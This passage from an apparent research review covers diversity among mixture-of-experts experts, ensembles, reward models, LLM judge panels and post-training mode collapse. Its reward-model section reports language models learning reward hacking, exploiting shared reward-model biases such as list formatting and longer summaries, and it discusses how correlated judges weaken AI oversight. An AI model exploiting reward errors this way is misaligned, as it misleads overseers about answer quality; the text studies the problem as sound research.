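Written as lists, the two experts' weights are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1). Their dot product is 0, so they are orthogonal. But for the input (1, 0), both experts return (1, 0). For (1, 1), they return (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The similarity of the outputs therefore depends on the input as well as the weights. If most inputs lie close to the first axis, the two experts are nearly interchangeable.

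The dot product of the two outputs for an input x is xᵀW₁ᵀW₂x. Orthogonal weights guarantee only that the diagonal entries of W₁ᵀW₂ add up to zero, but the outputs are orthogonal on every input only if the whole expression is zero for every x. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, as their low effective rank shows, so experts with quite different weights may well produce similar outputs for them. Kim suggests that the experts' non-linear steps could make their outputs even more similar, but did not test this.

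Kim then added a penalty proportional to the overlap of the weights, but the overlap rose by 39 per cent at a low penalty strength, by 114 per cent at a moderate one, and to about five times its original value at the highest. Kim offers no firm explanation beyond interference with normal training. The weights were nearly orthogonal to begin with, so there was little overlap to remove.

The overlap of the outputs hardly changed. Across seven strengths of the penalty, the correlation between output overlap and weight overlap was −0.293, which is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the 95 per cent confidence interval from seven points runs from −0.86 to 0.59, and output overlap varied little, from 0.56 to 0.59 in the settings that Kim lists. The large gap between a weight overlap of 0.0005 and an output overlap of 0.57 is more convincing,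 but it comes from one small model.

Omi and colleagues measured far lower output similarity, with an average cosine of about 0.025 between experts in models trained with a load-balancing loss. They averaged the cosines without squaring them, so positive and negative values cancel. Two pairs with similarities of 0.8 and −0.8 average 0 by this method and 0.64 by Kim's. They also included all pairs of experts, whether or not the router ever selects them together, and reported the value from the layer where it was lowest. Because the methods differ, these numbers can't establish whether the two studies disagree about how redundant experts are.

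Changing the router seems to work better than changing the experts' weights. Omi and colleagues replaced the load-balancing loss with a penalty that makes the router's weight vectors, one per expert, orthogonal and equal in length. Similar tokens then continue to go to the same experts. The similarity of the experts' outputs fell from about 0.025 to between 0.003 and 0.004, and every expert stayed in use.

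He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Function Over Form*, got a less favorable result with a related penalty. They trained models with 4.8 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, and compared the experts' outputs by CKA, the score used earlier to compare layers. Making the router's lists orthogonal made the experts' outputs very distinct but distributed tokens very unevenly, with some experts receiving few. This penalty ignored the length of each list, which may explain the difference, because a longer list can produce higher scores and send more tokens to its expert.

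### More experts in use without better accuracy

Spreading the load more evenly among experts may not improve the model. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a classifier with seven experts and no load-balancing loss to recognise emotions from speech, its transcript and recordings of the speaker's movements. The effective expert count was 1.88 in the basic version. It rose to 3.25 when the three kinds of input exchanged information before reaching the router, and different emotions began to go to different experts.

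Average accuracy was 66.5 per cent before the change and 67.8 per cent after it. This difference is well within the variation between runs, since the basic version alone ranged from 58 to 72 per cent across six random seeds. Among the three basic runs with routing data, the most accurate was also the most collapsed, with an effective count of 1.53. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts had not learned complementary functions, so using more of them did not help.

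The experiment rules out a gain of more than about seven percentage points but not a smaller one. The effective count is an average over individual inputs, so its rise from 1.88 to 3.25 means that a typical prediction drew on more experts, not that more experts were in use overall. Separate counts of each expert's inputs show collapse in the basic version, where three of the seven experts received no inputs in the worst run. The training set had fewer than 4,000 examples, perhaps too few for seven experts to learn different things.

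Results are somewhat more favourable to diversity in large language models, which have far more data. Of the methods that He and colleagues compared, the one with the most even load had the most similar expert outputs. The orthogonal router had distinct outputs but a skewed load, and it scored lowest on MMLU, at 34.4 per cent against 36.9 for the even-load method. Distinct experts therefore seem to be of little use if some of them rarely receive any tokens. He and colleagues' own method, which penalises pairs of experts for receiving too many of the same tokens, produced distinct outputs with a less skewed load and scored 37.2 per cent.

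Methods that reduce redundancy improved quality modestly and training speed more. Omi and colleagues' orthogonal router cut the number of training tokens needed to reach the same prediction error by about 36 per cent. Zheng and colleagues made the most similar experts compete, so that the router would be less likely to select both for the same token. After 500 billion training tokens, their smaller model scored 21.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 20.5 per cent with ordinary routing. These experiments don't show that diversity caused the gains, because each method also changes how evenly or how consistently the experts learn.

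### Experts across pretraining

OLMoE's developers released 244 checkpoints, which makes it the best-documented model for following experts through pretraining. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 11 of them, from 20 billion to about 5 trillion training tokens, to test whether experts came to specialise in moral content. At each checkpoint, the study fed the same sentences to all 64 experts in every layer and trained a simple classifier on each expert's output to tell morally charged sentences from neutral ones.

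None of the experts became specialists. In the best layer, average accuracy was already 92.1 per cent at the first of these checkpoints and rose to 93.7 per cent by the last. The Gini coefficient of the experts' accuracies never exceeded 0.018, so all the experts were about equally informative. The five most accurate experts changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next.

This is a narrow test of specialisation. Every expert's input already contained the information about moral content, and an expert can pass it on while computing something unrelated to morality. A classifier would then succeed on all 64 outputs even if the experts computed very different functions. Moral content is also only one topic, so the result doesn't show that OLMoE's experts failed to specialise in general.

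Having the same information in every expert did not make that information more robust to noise. When Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the representations, OLMoE lost the moral information at about a quarter of the noise level that a comparable model without experts could withstand. The combined output of OLMoE's experts was on average 74 times smaller than the ordinary block's output in the other model, so the same amount of noise obscured it more easily.

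Zhou and colleagues did find specialisation in OLMoE when they looked at neurons. Different domains already relied on different neurons after 20 billion tokens, and continued to do so throughout training. However, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during pretraining, while the ranking of whole experts was fairly stable. Across OLMoE and two other open model families, the rank correlation for neurons between neighbouring checkpoints was between 0.84 and 0.94 during pretraining. It was above 0.99 during post-training, which barely changed the ranking. Tracking only how much each expert contributes would have missed most of the reorganisation during pretraining.

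Both studies of OLMoE start too late to show how the pattern formed. The first public checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, only 0.4 per cent of the training run, but the domains had apparently already separated by then. Studies of other models give some idea of the earlier period. Zheng and colleagues report that the router at first sends most tokens to a few experts and only gradually brings in the rest. In the models that Omi and colleagues trained with a load-balancing loss, the experts' outputs became more alike during most of training, with the largest increase in similarity near the start. The router can therefore spread tokens across more experts while the experts become more similar.

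Wang, Xu and colleagues studied only finished models, so nobody knows whether the committees of experts form early or whether domains come to share more experts during training. Sharing could increase without the model converging on a single process. For example, an expert that helps to place the word "the" in both legal and chemical texts would raise the overlap between domains, but that overlap would not be evidence of what the model aims at.

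## What disagreement within an ensemble shows

Each member of an ensemble is a complete model that gives its own answer, so researchers can compare the answers directly and check whether their differences improve the combined result. It is hard to tell what differences between experts within a single model achieve, because later layers combine the experts' outputs before the model answers. For ensembles of classifiers, researchers usually record the disagreement rate, which is how often two members predict different classes. For ensembles that predict a number, they record how widely the members' predictions spread around their average.

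### Why spread lowers the error of an average

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much an ensemble gains from spread. Suppose member i predicts vᵢ, the true value is t, and the ensemble's answer is the average prediction v̄. Each member's error has two parts:

vᵢ − t = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − t).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of both parts plus the cross term 2(vᵢ − v̄)(v̄ − t). The cross term disappears in the average over members, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

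(v̄ − t)² = average of (vᵢ − t)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the members' mean squared error minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, with a mean of 6.5. The average prediction is 10.5, and each member is 2.5 away from it, so the spread is 6.25. The ensemble's squared error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25.

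If the first member predicts 12 instead of 8, its squared error is still 4 and the members' mean squared error is still 6.5. But both predictions are now too high, and averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that members share. The spread falls to 0.25, and the ensemble's squared error rises to 6.25.

Calculating the spread does not require knowing the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples for five small networks. At each step they picked the one of 800 random inputs on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned better this way than from random examples. If the spread is large, the members' average error must also be large, because the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative. But a small spread does not guarantee a small error, since predictions of 12 and 13 have the same spread whether the true value is 12.5 or 10.

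The formula also shows that more disagreement helps only if the members do not become less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase disagreement by withholding different training examples from each network, but found no consistent gain.

### Random starts give more variety than one run

Ensembles of modern networks usually consist of copies with the same design and training data. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why such copies differ enough to be useful. They trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and compared them with checkpoints from a single run and with versions of a finished network perturbed by switching off random units or shifting its weights.

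Checkpoints and perturbed versions made much the same predictions as the network they came from, even when their weights were far from the original. Networks trained from new random starts disagreed more at the same accuracy. The researchers also tested the classifiers on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in their training data. On these, the predicted probabilities diverged by 0.384 on one measure for separate runs, 0.153 for checkpoints of one run and at most 0.155 for perturbed versions.

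*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still gives this as an explanation of why ensembles trained from random starts work well. It adds that ensembles commonly have five members and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

### Forcing networks to disagree

Training can encourage more disagreement than arises naturally. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the effect on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions. Rewarding differences improved 73 per cent of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61 per cent of the ensembles of large networks worse and did not significantly change another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, the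 strongest reward for disagreement lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent.

The reason is that large classifiers are confident and correct on most images. When members predict a number, one that predicts 8 can offset one that predicts 13 if the true value lies between them. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so when one classifier loses confidence in the right class, another that is already close to 1 has little room to offset it. Suppose two members both give the right class a probability of 0.99. Their cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.01. If training pushes one of them down to 0.60, the mean loss of the members rises to 0.26. Their average probability is 0.795, which gives the ensemble a loss of 0.23. Averaging therefore recovers only 0.03 of the 0.25 increase in the members' mean loss.

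Abe and colleagues found that the pressure to disagree mostly affected images that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. It would do no harm if it affected only images that the ensemble was going to get wrong. They also confirmed that large networks trained to predict numbers can still benefit from forced disagreement, as their explanation implied.

An ensemble can gain some variety without making its members less accurate, for example by combining different network designs that are equally accurate. Abe and colleagues assembled over a thousand ensembles from existing networks and found that mixing designs improved the ensembles slightly. Choosing more accurate members improved them far more, even though these members disagreed less.

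### Reward models that share their mistakes

Ensembles of reward models have a direct use in AI alignment. A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. If several reward models make different errors, an answer that exploits one of them should get low scores from the others.

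In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch, each with a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task at each size. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models picked the better of two summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

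When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. In another test, reward models selected the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the selected summary with an ordinary one. The selected summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90 per cent with five that differed in their pretraining seeds. Most of the gain therefore required separate pretraining, which takes far more compute than separate fine-tuning.

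Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled answers from the language model and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Disagreement grew during training, especially between reward models with different pretraining seeds. The reward models were fixed, but they disagreed more because the language model's answers moved away from those that people had compared, and the reward models extrapolated differently. In this setting, a rise in disagreement would be a more useful warning than a fall.

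This warning fails when all the members extrapolate in the same way. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent with the ensemble and with three of its members. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. In training to summarise online posts, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Every member scored these changes as improvements, so averaging could not correct them.

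*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. A larger ensemble averages out independent errors, but if its members share a bias, training converges on the behaviour that the biased average rewards.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Developers now also use panels of language models as judges of other models' answers. More judges add less than their number suggests if their errors are correlated. For J judges with equally variable errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, the panel is worth

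J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

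Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot reveal an error the evaluators share, without outside information about quality or further assumptions. Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all three judges may overrate it by 5. The scores and the disagreement are identical in both cases.

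Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of the 120 test problems, and at least one was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems. The answer with the highest average score from the five reward models was correct for only 10 per cent. This was about three percentage points better than single reward models did on average, so the ensemble helped but missed most of the possible gain.

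Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in an ensemble are wrong on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that this rate can differ even between ensembles with the same individual and pairwise error rates. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair has 10 wrong questions in common. If those 10 are the same for every pair, all three models get them wrong. If each pair has a different 10, at least one model is right on every question. A method that picks one of the three answers to each question could therefore reach at most 90 per cent accuracy in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

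Even when some model is right, the others may outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

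### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Accurate models often agree because both are right, so comparing models of different ability requires an estimate of how much they would agree by chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that adjusts for this chance agreement, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

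For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p and q, and every question has m options, the agreement expected from independent models is

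A₀ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(m − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, if wrong answers are spread evenly. The final measure is

CAPA = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

It is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence.

If each model gives a single answer instead of probabilities, 1 − A is the disagreement rate d and 1 − A₀ is the disagreement d₀ expected from independent models, so CAPA equals 1 − d/d₀. Fort and colleagues had already derived d₀, which is the upper limit in their plots of disagreement against accuracy. The invented example below shows two ten-class classifiers at an early checkpoint and in two possible later states.

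| Checkpoint | Accuracy of each | Observed disagreement | Expected if independent | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 50% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Late, first possibility | 90% | 18% | 19% | 0.05 |
| Late, second possibility | 90% | 10% | 19% | 0.47 |

Disagreement falls steeply in both cases. In the first case, higher accuracy accounts for the whole fall, and the models have become more independent. In the second, their remaining errors overlap far more than before. Fort and colleagues used a cruder correction, dividing disagreement by the error rate. With that correction, two independent models would score 1.56 at 60 per cent accuracy and 1.89 at 90 per cent, even though their independence had not changed.

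### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, and the trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The evidence is correlational because nobody has a way to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

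Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) independently found the same trend using a simpler measure on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. On one leaderboard, the answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among three wrong options. Pairs that shared a developer or a base architecture tended to have more matching errors. More accurate pairs also had more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture.

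Two models can give the same wrong answers without working alike. Some wrong options are especially plausible, and any two models that choose them will match. Mistakes in the answer key can have a similar effect, because good models that agree on the right answer are marked wrong together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the effect of answer-key mistakes on 15 small models that estimated quantities. The models' errors were strongly correlated, and removing the 5.5 per cent of items with suspect answers changed their shared error by only about 5 per cent. The effect of such mistakes on multiple-choice tests and more capable models remains uncertain.

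In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested which differences between 38 models predicted fewer shared errors on ten benchmarks. To account for tempting wrong options, they estimated chance agreement on each question from the wrong answers of other models. One measure was how poorly two models' texts compress together, which reflects differences in how the texts are ordered and structured. It had a modest negative correlation with shared errors, averaging −0.22. Five-model ensembles chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable ensembles. Once the compression measure was held fixed, differences in the meaning of the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts did not predict fewer shared errors. The results support choosing ensemble members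 for diversity, but only the kinds of diversity that predict fewer shared errors.

A higher correlation between errors does not imply a larger number of shared errors, either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

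pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose two weak models each accept 40 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both then accept the same 20.8 per cent of false claims. If two better models each accept 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5, both accept the same 5.5 per cent. The better pair shares far fewer errors, even though its errors are more than twice as correlated. But the better models are no more effective at catching each other's errors. The second model rejects 45 per cent of the false claims that the first accepts, compared with 48 per cent in the weak pair. If the better models' errors were independent, it would reject 90 per cent.

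Gorbett and colleagues used the formula to test the common advice to pair models from different families. They applied simple classifiers to the activations of 15 models to judge whether claims were true or false. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family. This gives less reason to hope that a different developer's model will catch what the first one misses, but it does not contradict the trend Goel and colleagues found.

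### Following disagreement across checkpoints

To log disagreement during training, a developer would train at least two models that differ only in their random seeds and save checkpoints of each at the same steps. At every checkpoint, all the models would answer the same fixed questions. The log should contain each model's accuracy, the disagreement rate, and the disagreement rate expected from independent models. It should also record how often two models give the same wrong answer and how often all the models are wrong.

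The last two numbers are more informative than raw disagreement because they count failures that voting cannot correct. Raw disagreement also includes every question on which one member is right and the other is wrong. Those cases become rarer as the members learn, which is a sign of success.

Errors could overlap more as training proceeds even if the models are not becoming more similar. Training removes the easy errors first, so the remaining ones may concentrate on questions with tempting wrong options. Tieman and Markou's per-question estimate of chance could help distinguish this effect from a real increase in similarity, but it requires other models for comparison. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues reported trends across finished models of different ability, so they did not measure whether errors become more alike while a given set of models trains.

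Contradictions can reveal some shared errors when correct answers are unavailable. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The method gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are both correct. Models that rarely contradict themselves could therefore still share many errors.

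### A single model has no members

All of these measures need at least two models, but a developer usually trains only one large model. Training five would take about five times as much compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ways to build ensembles of reward models with less compute, such as adding several small output networks or sets of extra weights to one pretrained model. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that sharing pretraining removes much of the useful variety, and Fort and colleagues found that checkpoints and perturbed copies of a model stay close to the original's predictions. Low disagreement among such members may come from how they were built, so it is weak evidence that the model is right.

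Disagreement between whole models also gives little information about how any one of them is organised internally. Two copies could agree on every test question because both have learned the same collection of context-dependent habits, or because both pursue the same objective. The reward models that favoured lists had similar training data and a similar flaw, which is enough to explain their agreement even if none of them had converged on a single objective.

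## How varied a model's answers remain after post-training

A developer with only one model can still get different answers by asking it the same question many times, because a language model picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. The answers usually vary much less after post-training, partly because the model gives fewer wrong answers and partly because it gives a narrower range of good ones.

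### Counting answers by meaning

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers. A mode is a group of answers that are essentially the same. A collapsed model asked ten times for a sea story might write ten differently worded stories about a lighthouse keeper.

The Vendi score is an effective number that takes such similarity into account. A text encoder turns each of K answers into a vector, with similar meanings giving vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarities between all the vectors form a K-by-K table. Dividing the table by K makes its eigenvalues sum to 1, so each can be treated as a share of the total. The Vendi score is the effective number of these shares, much as effective rank is for a matrix.

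Suppose four answers form two pairs. The answers in each pair have the same meaning, and the two pairs have nothing in common. The table is

1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1

Dividing by four gives eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is 0.693, and the Vendi score is exp(0.693), or 2. If the similarity between the two pairs were 0.5 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score would be about 1.75. A plain effective number would be 4 in both cases if all four answers had different wording.

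The result depends on the encoder. If the encoder places two opposing opinions close together because they are about the same subject, the score counts them as little more than one answer.

In an early study of post-training, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference when the task was following instructions.

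### Three routes through Olmo 3's post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from the same base model by three routes. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly, and went through the same three stages with different data. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

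The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Their main measure was the average cosine distance between answers, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring this, so the results don't reflect any variety of perspectives within it. The table gives the average over all tasks as a percentage of the base model's value.

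| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT, when it trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct row is harder to interpret because SFT for Instruct started from the Think model that had already finished SFT. Variety fell to 38 per cent during Think's SFT, rose to 62 per cent during Instruct's SFT, which used examples from a wider range of sources, and fell again during DPO. SFT therefore reduced variety with one dataset and partly restored it with another.

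Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter at least as much as the method, and advise developers to draw SFT examples from more than two models. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in other ways, since the Instruct examples left out the written reasoning and added new kinds of task. An experiment that changed only the number of source models would be more convincing.

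Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in Think, mainly in code and summaries, and slightly reduced it in Instruct. The procedure was the same for both, so the researchers suggest that Think had little variety left to lose. These are averages, and the effect differed greatly between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's.

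RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its variants solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. How much variety it kept depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent, while those rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent.

### More words and fewer ideas

Counting distinct words and phrases would not have revealed the loss of diversity in meaning, because the post-trained model, Think, answered story prompts with much the same story in different words. Karouzos and colleagues counted the different sequences of one to five tokens in each set of answers and adjusted the count for length. On story prompts, this lexical score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

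Lexical scores rise when a model rewords an answer, even if the content stays the same. They also fall when a model repeats phrases within one answer, as base models often do, so part of the increase may reflect less repetitive writing. Across all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, meaning that a set of 16 answers was only as diverse as fewer than two completely different ones.

Stories from Think and Instruct were less varied than the base model's, but a language model acting as judge preferred them more than 97 per cent of the time. This training therefore helps a reader who wants one good story, but makes it harder to get sixteen different ones.

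Post-training may also have done harm on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, where Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety. A classifier that detects contradictions still found many between Think's answers, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these reflected different viewpoints or inconsistency.

### How much of the loss is the removal of mistakes

Training can make a model's answers more alike by removing many different mistakes, even if the correct answers stay as varied as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again with the incorrect answers removed, on six tasks with checkable answers.

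Removing wrong answers accounted for only 17 per cent of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions about their form. The share was 36 to 43 per cent in mathematics, 62 per cent on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and more than 90 per cent on HumanEval, another programming test. The encoder may have missed some of the loss on HumanEval, because Think's correct solutions were still fairly uniform when compared by program structure.

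On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of about 1.7, and Think's and Instruct's scored between 1.3 and 1.6. The base model got 8 or 9 of its 16 answers right, compared with about 15 for Think. A larger set of answers normally contains more variety, so this comparison understates how much the correct answers narrowed.

Variety can help when a developer samples several answers and takes a majority vote. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its written reasoning suppressed were both right about 49 per cent of the time. Voting added 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues link the larger gain to RL-Zero's correct solutions, which were twice as varied as Think's. But two different correct solutions count the same in a vote as two identical ones. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered, so the variety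 among correct solutions was probably a sign of scattered mistakes rather than the cause of the gain.

### Why maximising reward narrows the answers

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give to each answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they differ. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. One might expect the penalty to preserve variety, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the best possible solution is often narrow.

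That solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For two answers A and B, the ratio of their probabilities becomes

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Suppose answers A and B start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, A becomes exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as B, so the model gives A 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, A becomes exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as B, so in practice the model would never give B, even though its reward is almost as high.

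*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer keeps some probability. This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, and a user who samples a few hundred answers could not distinguish zero from a very small probability.

RLVR usually gives two correct answers the same reward. Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A 30 per cent of the time, correct answer B 2 per cent, and wrong answers otherwise. Under a weak penalty, training nearly eliminates the wrong answers, and A rises to 94 per cent and B to 6 per cent. A remains 15 times as likely as B, whatever the penalty strength β.

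In this second case, however, the formula does not explain why correct answers would become less varied, because the effective number of correct answers is 1.26 both before and after training. If RLVR lowers that number, something else must be responsible.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path training takes. In their simplified model, each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward). In the example, the average reward is 0.32, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.68. A's score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.68, or about 0.20, and B's at 0.02 × 0.68, or about 0.01. A therefore pulls further ahead, although B is just as good. Both scores rise more slowly as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantage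 shrinks towards zero.

Sinha and colleagues write that this result holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective is still the expected reward. But adding the penalty changes the objective, and the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the ratio between the probabilities of equally good answers returns to its starting value at the optimum. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes training with little or no penalty and the second describes where training with a penalty would end. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so the first account is more relevant to it.

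Other researchers emphasise the direction of the divergence. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), mainly penalises the trained model for producing answers that the starting model rarely gave. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), mainly penalises it for dropping answers that the starting model gave. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice is key to preserving diversity and has been neglected. *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a training method based on forward KL. But GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the size of β and the differences in reward. When two answers have equal rewards, neither direction makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other.

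Both mathematical accounts lead to remedies that change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add β ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) to the reward of the rarer correct answer, B. In the example with β = 0.1, this would add 0.27, just enough to make B as likely as A. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears among the current samples. On a grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm settled on one, while their version found all four.

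### Policy entropy and what it can forecast

Comparing meanings at every training step takes a lot of compute, so many researchers monitor policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it answers the training prompts. Policy entropy is 0 if the model always gives one token all the probability, and 0.693 if it always splits the probability evenly between two tokens.

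Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as the models learned mathematics and programming. They did not use a KL penalty or any other means of keeping entropy up. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps, and both then levelled off.

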